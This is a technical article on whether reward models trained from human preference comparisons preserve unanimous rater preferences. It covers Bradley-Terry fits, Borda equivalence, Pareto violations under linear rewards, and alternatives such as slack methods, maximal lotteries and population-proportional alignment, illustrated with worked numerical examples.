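A reward model always ranks an answer above one that every rater considers worse if it can give each answer any score and every rater has compared every pair. It can reverse that order if the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. Neural reward models fit neither description exactly, so both results apply to them only in part.

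### Free scores and equal comparisons

At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. Write $p(x,y)$ for the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the condition for answer $x$ is

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\bigl(r(x) - r(y)\bigr) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x,y)$$

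The right-hand side is the Borda count of $x$ divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is the number of rivals the model expects $x$ to beat when compared once with each. The fit therefore makes each answer's predicted wins equal its average wins per rater.

It follows that rewards and Borda counts produce the same order. Add one half to both sides, and write it on the left as $\sigma(r(x)-r(x))$. The left-hand side is then $S(r(x))$, where

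$$S(t) = \sum_{y} \sigma\bigl(t - r(y)\bigr)$$

and the sum runs over all answers, including $x$. The function $S$ is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$, so an answer has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

In the example with five raters, the fitted chances of winning add up as they should:

| Answer | Fitted chances against its two rivals | Sum | Borda points divided by 5 |
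|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke (a) | 0.42 and 0.78 | 1.20 | 6/5 |
| Mild joke (b) | 0.58 and 0.82 | 1.40 | 7/5 |
| Refusal (c) | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.40 | 2/5 |

The order is b, a, c, which keeps the unanimous preference for the mild joke over the refusal. The Borda count satisfies Pareto efficiency, so it keeps unanimous preferences in any profile.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this equivalence in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. The loss has no minimum on some profiles, such as those on which all five raters put the refusal last, so they added a small penalty on the squared rewards, which guarantees a minimum. The penalty adds a multiple of $r(x)$ to the left-hand side of the condition. That side still increases with the reward, so the order is still the Borda order. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025)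 points out that a policy trained on these rewards without a penalty for drifting from the starting model would always give the answer with the most Borda points.

### Unequal comparisons

Real datasets contain many comparisons of some pairs and none of others. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied such data in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. One of their motivating cases was a project that pooled online workers' judgements of kidney patients to decide who should have priority for a transplant.

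The first requirement considered was that $x$ score at least as high as $y$ whenever $x$ has beaten $y$ and never lost to it. This was too strict. If $x$ beats $y$ 100 times, $y$ beats $z$ once and $z$ beats $x$ once, all three scores would have to be equal, although the data clearly favour $x$ over $y$.

Their definition of Pareto efficiency therefore uses the whole record. If $x$ beat $y$ more often than it lost to $y$, and also won more often and lost less often than $y$ against every other answer, then the fit must score $x$ at least as high as $y$. The Bradley-Terry model and many similar models meet this condition. To see why, suppose the fit scored $x$ below $y$. Swapping the two scores would make the data more likely, because the answer with more wins and fewer losses would then have the higher score, so the original scores could not have been the best fit.

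In the example, the mild joke and the refusal have the same record against the sharp joke, two wins and three losses. The definition does not apply because it requires a strictly better record. The exchange argument still works because the mild joke's 5–0 record against the refusal is enough to make the exchange an improvement.

The argument fails when different raters have judged the two answers. Suppose only raters 1 to 3 compare the two jokes, and all three prefer the sharp one. Only raters 4 and 5 compare the sharp joke with the refusal, and both prefer the refusal. Only rater 1 compares the mild joke with the refusal, and prefers the mild joke. The best fit gives the refusal a reward about 1.4 higher than the mild joke's, although all five raters prefer the mild joke. This happens because the refusal beat the sharp joke and the mild joke lost to it, even though those results came from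 raters with opposite views of the sharp joke. If a second rater compares the mild joke with the refusal, the refusal still ranks higher, but a third comparison puts the mild joke ahead.

Free scores are not enough to protect unanimity when different groups label different pairs. Stanford's textbook chapter warns about this imbalance, noting that the effective Borda score depends on who annotates which pairs.

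Unequal numbers alone need not cause a problem. If the developer draws both answers independently from the starting model and asks a random rater to compare them, common answers appear more often than rare ones, but every answer is compared with its rivals in the same proportions. The derivation above still works if we weight each rival by its frequency, and the resulting order still respects unanimity. A version of this result from Stanford states that direct preference optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to its Borda score. But the derivation shows only that the factors and scores have the same order. With the rewards from the example, a penalty strength of 1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the factors for the mild joke, the sharp joke and the refusal are in the ratio 4.7 to 3.5 to 1, while their Borda points are in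 the ratio 3.5 to 3 to 1.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons protects majorities less than it protects unanimous groups. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, x beats both y and z by 3 to 2, and y beats z by 10 to 1. The majority order is x, y, z, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks y first because its many wins over z raise its score. When they sampled datasets with three answers and a consistent majority order, the fit departed from that order in 16.6% of cases. The fit for the two jokes shows that this can also happen when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

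### Rewards that are sums of features

To score answers that no rater has seen, Ge and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numbers, its feature vector $\mathbf{x}$, and give it the reward

$$r_\theta(x) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x} \rangle = \sum_k \theta_k x_k$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights. If one feature measures humour and another disrespect, for example, the weights determine how much humour makes up for a given amount of disrespect. Each rater has personal weights, which determine that rater's ranking. The aggregation rule receives the rankings but not the weights, and must return a ranking that some single set of weights can produce.

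Under this restriction, the model can no longer fit each pair separately. Raising the weight on humour to correct the order of two answers also changes the reward gap between every other pair of answers that differ in humour. A fit that minimises total loss may then order one pair wrongly to do better on the rest.

Ge and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that this can happen even to a unanimous pair. The theorem covers every rule that minimises a loss of the form

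$$\sum_{x \neq y} n_{x \succ y}\; \ell\bigl(r_\theta(y) - r_\theta(x)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is non-negative, takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere, and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions, as do the hinge and exponential losses, two other common choices in machine learning. For every such loss, there are feature vectors and rankings for which the rule violates weak Pareto. The violation doesn't depend on missing data, since each rater ranks all the answers.

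### The six-answer construction

The proof uses three answers, here called D, E and F, and a near-copy of each that differs from the original by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The table shows a version with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and five raters. Raters 1 to 3 put a weight of 1 on each feature, and raters 4 and 5 put −1 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

| Answer | Features | Reward for raters 1–3 | Reward for raters 4–5 | Fitted reward |
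|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| D′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| E | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| E′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Raters 1 to 3 rank six answers, from best to worst, as D, D′, E, E′, F′, F. Raters 4 and 5 rank them F′, F, E′, E, D′, D. The two groups disagree about every pair except F′ and F, where all five raters prefer F′. But the Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons has weights of about 0.26 and 0.02, which put F′ below F.

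To see why, suppose the model is trained only on comparisons among D, E and F. Three of the five raters prefer D to E, E to F and D to F, so the loss is lowest when E's reward is halfway between those of D and F. D has two units of the first feature, E has one and F has none, so the first feature alone produces this spacing and the best weight for the second is zero. F′ then has a lower reward than F because it has slightly less of the first feature. F′ can rank above F only if the second feature's weight is more than half the first's.

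The unanimous pair contributes too little to the total loss to bring this about. With the near-copies included, each comparison among D, E and F occurs in four nearly identical versions, but there is only one comparison between F′ and F. The features of F′ and F are also so similar that the loss on this pair is about 0.69 per rater whichever ranks higher. Changing the weights to about 0.215 and 0.108 would bring F′ level with F with the smallest increase in total loss. This would reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by 0.001 per rater and increase the loss on the other fourteen pairs by nearly 0.003. The fitted model therefore gives F′ a 49.9% chance of beating F, although every rater chose F′.

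The general proof has the same structure. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, each copy coincides with its original, and the loss for six answers is four times the loss for three plus a constant, so the same weights minimize both losses. Ge and colleagues choose the split between the two groups and the direction in which F′ differs from F so that these weights favour F for any small positive $\varepsilon$. They then show that the best weights stay close to these weights when $\varepsilon$ is slightly above zero, so F still ranks above F′.

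The published proof contains a small slip. It moves F′ by $-\varepsilon$ in the first feature and $\delta\varepsilon$ in the second, with $\delta$ below 1, but raters with weights (1, 1) would then prefer F to F′. Giving them weights $(1, 2/\delta)$ instead repairs the proof. (The table uses $\delta = 2$, which is possible for the Bradley-Terry loss because the second feature's best weight is zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero.)

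### Whether the violation matters

A reasonable objection is that F′ and F are almost identical and a reward gap of 0.002 hardly affects training. With a penalty strength of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, the gap would change the ratio of F′'s probability to F's by only about 2%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ instead of 0.01, the unanimous pair influences the weights enough for the fit to rank F′ above F.

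But the two answers need to be similar only because the example is small. Suppose F′ has features (−1, 2), so that every rater prefers it to F by a full unit, and the two are the only answers to one prompt. Suppose the dataset also contains 1,000 other prompts, each with three answers whose features differ as those of D, E and F do, and that all five raters compare every pair of answers to each prompt. The fitted weights are then about 0.27 and 0.01, so the model scores F′ 0.24 below F and gives it a 44% chance of winning a comparison that it won 5 to 0. About a hundred of these three-answer prompts are enough to reverse the unanimous preference. This version seems more worrying for developers, since any one pair is a tiny part of a large dataset.

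### A unanimous ranking is always available

In the model of Ge and colleagues, the feature space always allows a ranking that avoids these violations. Each rater's ranking comes from some set of weights, so a rule can always adopt one fixed rater's ranking. Such a dictatorship satisfies weak Pareto, but not anonymity.

Averaging the raters' weights satisfies both conditions, provided their units are comparable. If every rater prefers $x$ to $y$, then for any positive $w_i$

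$$\Bigl\langle \sum_i w_i \theta_i,\; \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \Bigr\rangle = \sum_i w_i \langle \theta_i, \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rangle > 0$$

because every term in the sum is positive. In the six-answer example, the plain average of the raters' weights is (0.2, 0.6), which ranks the answers D, D′, E, E′, F′, F. This order agrees with the majority on every pair as well as with the unanimous preference for F′. The Bradley-Terry fit could have returned it, but the loss was lower elsewhere.

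Under a linear version of Harsanyi's theorem, collective weights that respect unanimity for every feature vector an answer could have must be a sum of the raters' weights with no negative coefficients. The fitted weights (0.26, 0.02) don't meet this condition because they equal about 0.02 times the first group's weights minus 0.24 times the second group's. The fit in effect counts raters 4 and 5 negatively. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines its utilitarian standard as a weighted average of individual weights and cites Harsanyi's theorem in support.

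A developer usually can't compute this average, because many different weights produce the same ranking. Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that searches only among rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

### Rules that use only majorities

Another possible repair is to ignore the size of each majority. A 5–0 vote would then count the same as a 3–2 vote, so the fit could not contradict a unanimous vote merely because the sizes of other majorities outweighed it. Without the linear restriction, Copeland's rule does this and satisfies Pareto efficiency. Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on which answer wins each majority vote returns the majority order whenever some set of weights can produce it.

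Their Theorem 3.7 shows, however, that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates weak Pareto on some profile. The proof uses nine answers with four features. Four positive answers each have 1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest, and four negative answers have −1 in place of the 1. The ninth answer, a compromise, has 1/5 on every feature.

No rule that produces a linear reward can rank the compromise first. The compromise's reward is one fifth of the sum of four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among them. One of the other eight answers has a reward equal to that largest absolute value, so it ranks above the compromise.

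Each of five raters submits a ballot that ranks one positive answer first, the compromise second, the other positive answers next and the negative answers last. No positive answer is first on more than two ballots, so the compromise beats every rival by majority vote. For each positive answer, Ge and colleagues construct a set of ballots on which that answer never comes first, while all the majority directions stay the same. If the rule ranks positive answer 2 above the compromise, for example, they use ballots with positive answers 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4 in first place. All five raters then prefer the compromise to answer 2, but the rule still ranks answer 2 higher because the majority directions haven't changed. If the rule ranks a negative answer above the compromise, it contradicts a unanimous preference on any of these sets of ballots, since every rater puts the negative answers last.

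Each of these profiles has a ranking that respects unanimity, but which ranking does so depends on which majorities are unanimous. A rule that records only the direction of each majority discards that information.

### Reward models that learn their features

A typical neural reward model computes a list of numbers for each text, called an embedding, and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Ge and colleagues justify the linear model by treating the embedding as fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also treats it as fixed and represents raters as directions in it. The theorem therefore applies directly if the developer freezes the network and trains only the final weights.

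Developers often train the whole network, which changes the embedding too. At a minimum of the loss, the final weights are still the best ones for the learned features, so the theorem does not rule out a violation. But training can now add a feature that separates F′ from F without moving the other answers, so raising F′'s score need not worsen the fit for D, E and F. A network flexible enough to do this for every pair would in effect score each answer independently, and with balanced comparisons it would rank them by Borda count.

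In a synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. The answers were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, utility was twice the number in half of the comparisons and zero in the other half. Average utility therefore keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops there from about 0.9 to 0.45. Numbers are much easier to tell apart than long texts, so the experiment doesn't show that reward models for language are equally flexible.

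Learned features may also be unable to reproduce every rater's ranking, although Ge and colleagues' theorem assumes they can. For example, a network's only relevant feature might be humour, while all raters want the funnier answer to a request for a joke and the more serious answer to a question about chemotherapy. The first preference needs a positive weight on humour and the second a negative one, so no single weight respects both unanimous preferences. A different loss would not help, but adding a feature for humour in reply to a request for a joke would, and full training might discover that feature.

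Evidence on how often such violations occur is limited. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tested an algorithm for linear rewards on synthetic and real preference data and found fewer violations of Pareto efficiency and majority consistency than with the linear Bradley-Terry fit. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed examples. The paper leaves non-linear reward models to future work. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and do not claim to have measured a problem in existing systems. The theorem is a good reason to check whether a fully trained reward model reverses unanimous pairs, but it does not imply that many will be reversed.

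### Unseen answers and unseen raters

Pareto efficiency as defined so far concerns answers on the ballots, whereas a reward model has to score new ones. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) reformulate unanimity for this purpose. They use linear rewards for raters, but let the answers include any possible text and the raters include everyone in a population, whether or not they took part in labelling. They also add a margin $m$, since tiny differences may not matter. For all answers $x$ and $y$, the reward model $f$ must satisfy

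$$\text{if } \langle \theta_i, \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rangle > m \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } f(x) - f(y) > m$$

A margin of zero gives ordinary unanimity. With a margin of 0.05, the condition would not apply to F′ and F in the six-answer table, because each rater prefers F′ by only 0.01. In the version with 1,000 other prompts, each rater prefers F′ by a full unit, so the condition would apply and the Bradley-Terry fit would violate it.

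The margin makes sense only if the weights have a meaningful scale. Multiplying every rater's weights by 100 leaves all the rankings unchanged but turns a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 1. If raters choose with some randomness, asking them the same question repeatedly could reveal the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would choose F′ 50.25% of the time with a gap of 0.01 and about 73% of the time with a gap of 1. The condition also compares the raters' gaps with the gap in $f$, so a reward model could rank every unanimous pair correctly and still fail the condition because its scores are too close together.

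The two favourable results for free scores do not cover unseen answers, because an unrated answer's score does not appear in the loss and could be anything. A linear reward can score new answers, and it respects unanimity on all of them if its weights are a positive combination of the weights of everyone in the population. A neural network can also score new answers, but ordering the training pairs correctly does not guarantee that it will order other pairs correctly.

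Dai and Fleisig's condition is hard to test because it requires agreement across the whole population, including people who never rated the pair. If 45% of a population prefer the refusal to the mild joke, five people chosen at random will still all prefer the mild joke about 5% of the time. In many datasets only one rater has judged a given pair, so every such pair looks unanimous. A developer could establish agreement across the population only by asking many more people about the same pair.

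## Which rules keep unanimous preferences, and what do they cost?

Several rules keep every unanimous preference on the ballots without having to favour particular raters. They need different data and give up different properties. When the output is a distribution over answers instead of a ranking, they also differ in what they guarantee about an answer that every rater considers worse than another.

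### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds the collective ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers only answers that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most pairwise majority wins.

Suppose answers P, Q, R and S each have the value 1 on a different feature and 0 on the other three, and a blend, T, has 1/4 on all four. The reward of T is then always the average of the other four rewards. Five raters rank the answers from best to worst:

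| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Q, T, P, R, S |
| 3, 4 | R, T, P, Q, S |
| 5 | S, T, P, Q, R |

T beats all four rivals in majority votes, P beats three, Q two, R one and S none. The only unanimous preference is for T over P.

To test whether a position is available to an answer, the rule lists every pair whose order is already fixed, including the unanimous pairs, and looks for weights $\theta$ such that

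$$r_\theta(x) \ge r_\theta(y) + 1 \quad \text{for every pair in which } x \text{ must rank above } y$$

The gap of 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying all the weights by a positive constant scales every gap by that constant. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of answers. For the five ballots, the steps are as follows.

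1. T has the most wins, so the rule tries T first. T's reward would have to exceed each of the other four by 1, and therefore exceed their average by 1. But T's reward is their average, so the program has no solution.
2. P comes next, but putting P first would place it above T, which all five raters prefer.
3. Q passes the test. Weights of 1, 10, 0 and −1 on the features of P, Q, R and S give Q a reward of 10 and T a reward of 2.5.
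4. With Q in first place, T can take the second. P, R and S follow in order of their wins, and the same weights produce this order.

The resulting ranking is Q, T, P, R, S. Without the Pareto constraint, the rule would have put P first, even though every rater who compared P with T preferred T.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies weak Pareto and returns the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce it. It also puts an answer first if more than half the raters do, and the winner stays first if a rater moves it up their ballot. The rule is anonymous if it breaks ties in the number of wins without using the raters' identities.

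This rule is not separable. A separable rule that returns the same ranking for two panels of raters must also return it for the panels combined. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, stays separable when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, but the restricted version violates Pareto optimality. Adding a Pareto constraint fixes this but makes the rule non-separable. Developers who pool data from several countries or vendors might care about losing separability, but most would probably consider reversing a unanimous preference worse.

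The rule also assumes that some set of weights can produce each rater's ranking. Suppose the only feature is length, with values 0, 1 and 2 for three answers, and all raters like the medium-length answer best. No linear reward can rank it first. As *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out, the rule then cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing.

Even where the rule works, its guarantee covers only the answers on the ballots. In the six-answer example, raters 1 to 3 have weights (1, 1) and raters 4 and 5 have (−1, 0). The linear program could return the weights (500, 300), which give the majority order and keep the unanimous preference for F′ over F. All five raters would prefer a new answer with features (−1, 1.1) to F, but these weights give it a score 170 points lower than F's.

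To apply the rule, a developer needs to know which option the majority prefers in every pair and which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, or fitting weights to each rater's own comparisons and deriving a full ranking from the weights. The second method works only if the data record which comparisons came from the same person.

### Richer rewards and better-balanced comparisons

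In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) look for a fix that keeps ordinary loss-based training. Their main application is training guided by written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which treats each principle as a voter. Unanimity matters more there than with large rater panels, because three principles all agree far more often than fifty people do.

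Hollender and Kraiczy first try a more flexible reward model, but it fails. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a dataset on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. For degree 2, the dataset needs only eight answers. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable bound on the parameters. For width 2, the dataset needs 27 answers. In both proofs, they use enough answers to exhaust the model's flexibility and then add a near-copy of one of them, as in the linear case. This is consistent with the positive result for free scores, because a large enough network can fit any one dataset, even though each of these networks fails on some dataset. They conjecture that transformers of fixed size fail in the same way.

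They explain the failures in terms of a limited budget of total weight. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because every strongly scored comparison contradicts some rater. The fit therefore has to put its limited weight where it reduces the loss most. A single rater is enough to show this if the fitted weights must have length 1. Let the rater's own weights be (0.5, 1), and let three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05. The best weights of length 1 are about (0.998, 0.055), which put the third answer below the second. Almost all the weight goes to the first feature because the answers differ most on it.

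Changing the comparisons used in training can preserve unanimous preferences. The difference between two answers' feature vectors has a direction, which determines who prefers which answer, and a length, which affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear training respects unanimity, even for answers nobody has rated, if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two raters have weights pointing in different directions.

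For the Bradley-Terry loss there is a short way to see why. With $s$ for the reward lead of the rater's preferred answer,

$$\ln(1 + e^{-s}) = \ln\bigl(2\cosh(s/2)\bigr) - \tfrac{s}{2}$$

The first term is the same for $s$ and $-s$, so it does not depend on which answer the rater chose. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of $\theta$. The second term rewards $\theta$ for pointing the same way as the raters' weights $\theta_i$, and the best fit therefore has the direction

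$$\sum_i \frac{\theta_i}{\lVert \theta_i \rVert}$$

This is the kind of positive sum that Harsanyi's theorem requires, with each rater's weights scaled to length 1. In the six-answer example, the sum is about (0.12, 2.12), so F′ and the new answer with features (−1, 1.1) both score above F.

The method does not follow majorities. Raters 1 to 3 have identical weights, so their order is the majority order, but the fitted weights point well away from (1, 1). Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen under a broad class of losses. They doubt that it is a defect, because following the majority would make the weights jump from one group's to the other's as soon as the first group fell below half of the raters.

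If the length of comparisons varies with direction, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality even when the directions are spread evenly. A developer can make all comparisons equally long by dividing each difference by its length. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions and the available answers may differ mostly along a few of them. The developer would have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones.

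### Slack beside the linear reward

Instead of choosing new data, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives each answer its own correction $\varepsilon_x$, called slack:

$$r(x) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x} \rangle + \varepsilon_x$$

With enough slack any ranking is possible. The question is how little will do. The method first lists the pairs that the reward must order correctly. These are all the unanimous pairs and as many majority pairs as it can keep after dropping some to break cycles. A linear program then minimises the total slack:

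$$\min_{\theta, \varepsilon} \sum_x |\varepsilon_x| \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x) - r(y) \ge \eta \text{ for every required pair}, \quad -1 \le \theta_k \le 1$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin the developer chooses. Without the limits on $\theta$, the developer could meet the margins with almost no slack by multiplying the weights by a huge number.

The three answers in the earlier example have lengths 0, 1 and 2. If all raters prefer the medium answer to the long one and the long one to the short one, the smallest total slack with a margin of 1 is 1.5. The weight on length is then 0.5, which gives the answers linear rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The whole correction goes to the medium answer and raises its reward to 2.

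The reward with slack always satisfies weak Pareto, and it follows the majority order when the majorities have no cycle. The paper bounds the total slack for $m$ answers by $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, the amount needed to space the answers out without using the features. For three answers and a margin of $\eta = 1$, the bound is 2. Some profiles require slack of at least half this bound. Positive slack may only mean that the chosen margin was larger than the weights could reach, so it doesn't prove that a linear reward would have failed.

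Unrated answers have no slack, however, so a developer can deploy only the linear part, which may violate the same conditions. In the example, the linear part ranks the long answer above the medium one. Minimising slack also does not minimise the number of wrongly ordered pairs. In one of the paper's examples, with a single rater and four answers, the solution with the least slack orders four of the six pairs wrongly, while another weight gets only two wrong.

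The paper therefore adds a penalty to the objective for each required pair on which the linear part misses the margin:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} \max\bigl(0,\; \eta - \langle \theta, \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rangle\bigr)$$

In the four-answer example, $\lambda = 30$ raises the total slack from 3.03 to 4.95 and reduces the errors from four to two.

The linear part still has no Pareto guarantee, even when a suitable linear reward exists. If the majorities have no cycle, the penalty treats a 5–0 vote like a 3–2 vote. The linear part then depends only on the direction of each majority, so the theorem of Ge and colleagues about such rules applies to it. A much larger penalty for unanimous pairs would solve this whenever some permitted weights can order all of those pairs by the required margin.

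The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. They used data from the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four of these statements. The experiments sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each statement by 768 features. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the linear part reversed.

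| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All required pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Least slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The paper calls the overall improvement a 16.12% reduction, but the drop is 16.12 percentage points, which is about 92% of the errors. In the first row, the standard fit reverses about one unanimous pair in 45, which is a rough estimate of how often this happens in real data. These rates are for the pairs used in fitting, though. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a close fit is not surprising, and it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new statements.

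A better set of features could remove the need for slack. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies the tension between what a representation can express and what the conditions on the collective ranking require.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

All these rules give each answer a score, so they cannot reproduce a cycle. An example is the cycle from the proof of Arrow's theorem, in which raters 1 and 2 rank the two jokes and the refusal in the order a, b, c, raters 3 and 4 rank them b, c, a, and rater 5 ranks them c, a, b.

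A maximal lottery responds with probabilities. Imagine two players who each choose a distribution over the answers, draw one answer from it, and let a random rater decide which answer is better. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, write the payoff for answer $x$ against answer $y$ as

$$A_{xy} = \Pr[x \succ y] - \Pr[y \succ x]$$

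A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of this game, a distribution that no other distribution beats on average. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.2 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.2 for c over a, so the lottery picks answer a with probability 60%, b with 20% and c with 20%. Against a fixed choice of b, for example, the expected gain from drawing a (0.6 × 0.2) cancels the expected loss from drawing c (0.2 × 0.6).

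Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this equilibrium. It uses a model of pairwise preferences instead of a single reward, and trains the policy against other policies, often copies of itself.

A maximal lottery never selects an answer that all raters consider worse than another. Suppose everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, but the lottery $p$ gives $y$ positive probability. Then $y$ must have an expected payoff of zero against $p$, the same as $p$ has against itself. But $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against every answer and strictly better against $y$, so $x$ would have a positive payoff against $p$, and $p$ would not be an equilibrium.

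The lottery depends only on the share of raters who prefer each answer in each pair, so it is anonymous. But an answer can become less likely to be chosen when more raters prefer it. In a larger panel, if the margin of a over b grew from 0.2 to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the probability of a would fall from 60% to 50% and that of c would rise from 20% to 33%.

The lottery also gives minorities no weight whenever one answer beats every rival. On the original five ballots, the sharp joke beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so the lottery selects it every time. If one of the joke's three supporters switched sides, the lottery would never select it.

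### What a penalty for leaving the reference model changes

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, here called the reference model, weakens the Pareto guarantee. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the reference model, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\tau} \sum_z A_{yz}\, \pi(z)\Bigr)$$

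The exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model might give keeps a positive probability, including answers that all raters reject. The same is true of RLHF, where the reward replaces the sum.

A relative form of Pareto survives. If every rater prefers $x$ to $y$, the sum for $x$ exceeds the sum for $y$ by at least $\pi(x) + \pi(y)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)} > \frac{\mu(x)}{\mu(y)}$$

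Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, but the preferred answer may still be the less likely of the two. Suppose the reference model refuses 99% of the time and tells the mild joke 1% of the time, while all five raters prefer the joke. The trained model tells the joke only about 7% of the time with $\tau = 0.5$, but more than 99% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$. For RLHF, the relative form holds only if the reward model has ranked the pair correctly.

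The result depends on the type of penalty. Ma and colleagues, who use the game to choose among AI agents for a task, suggest penalising the squared probabilities and adding a cost for each agent. With equal costs, an agent that everybody prefers gets at least as much probability as its rival. If the preferred agent is expensive enough, the rival can get more. Their approach has the advantage of always giving a unique equilibrium, whereas any mixture of two evenly matched answers is a maximal lottery.

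### Population-proportional alignment

On the original ballots, two of the five raters rank the mild joke first, but a maximal lottery never selects it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes that each answer's probability should roughly match the share of people who rank it first.

A developer who knew every rater's favourite answer could pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite. This method, called random dictatorship, selects each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who favour it. It is anonymous because every rater has the same chance of being picked, and it never selects an answer that everyone considers worse than another.

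Pairwise win rates do not determine these shares, however. Suppose half the raters rank x, m, z and half rank z, m, x. Every comparison is an even split, and nobody likes m best. If the raters were spread equally over all six rankings, every comparison would still be an even split, but a third of the raters would like m best.

The method therefore uses an upper bound. Everyone who ranks $y_i$ first also prefers it to its strongest rival, so the share of such people is at most

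$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} \Pr[y_i \succ y]$$

and the policy divides the probability in proportion to these bounds:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the original ballots, the sharp joke has a bound of 0.6 and the mild joke 0.4. The refusal has a bound of zero because nobody prefers it to the mild joke. The table compares the rule with two others on both sets of ballots.

| Rule | Original ballots: a, b, c | Cycle: a, b, c |
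|---|---|---|
| Always the Borda winner | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Population-proportional | 60%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 40%, 20% |

The proportional probabilities match the true shares in both cases, but they don't always. In the example with x, m and z, every bound is one half, so each answer gets a third of the probability, and x and z each get only two thirds of their true share. The paper proves that each answer gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its true share. It also shows that with $M$ answers, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than $2/M$ of that share, which is two thirds for three answers.

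The paper proves that the rule is Pareto efficient in a non-strict sense, meaning that if everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ must get at least as much probability as $y$. A model that gave every answer the same probability would satisfy this definition. The formula guarantees more, since any answer that loses a comparison unanimously has a bound of zero and is never selected. The two answers in a unanimous pair can have equal probability only when both have zero, because everyone also prefers a third answer to $x$. In practice, a model has to estimate the win rates, and a small error will leave a unanimously rejected answer with a small positive probability.

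Proportionality is incompatible with always choosing an answer that beats every other by majority. A parameter $\beta$ lets the developer trade one for the other:

$$\pi(y_i) \propto u_i\, e^{\beta u_i}$$

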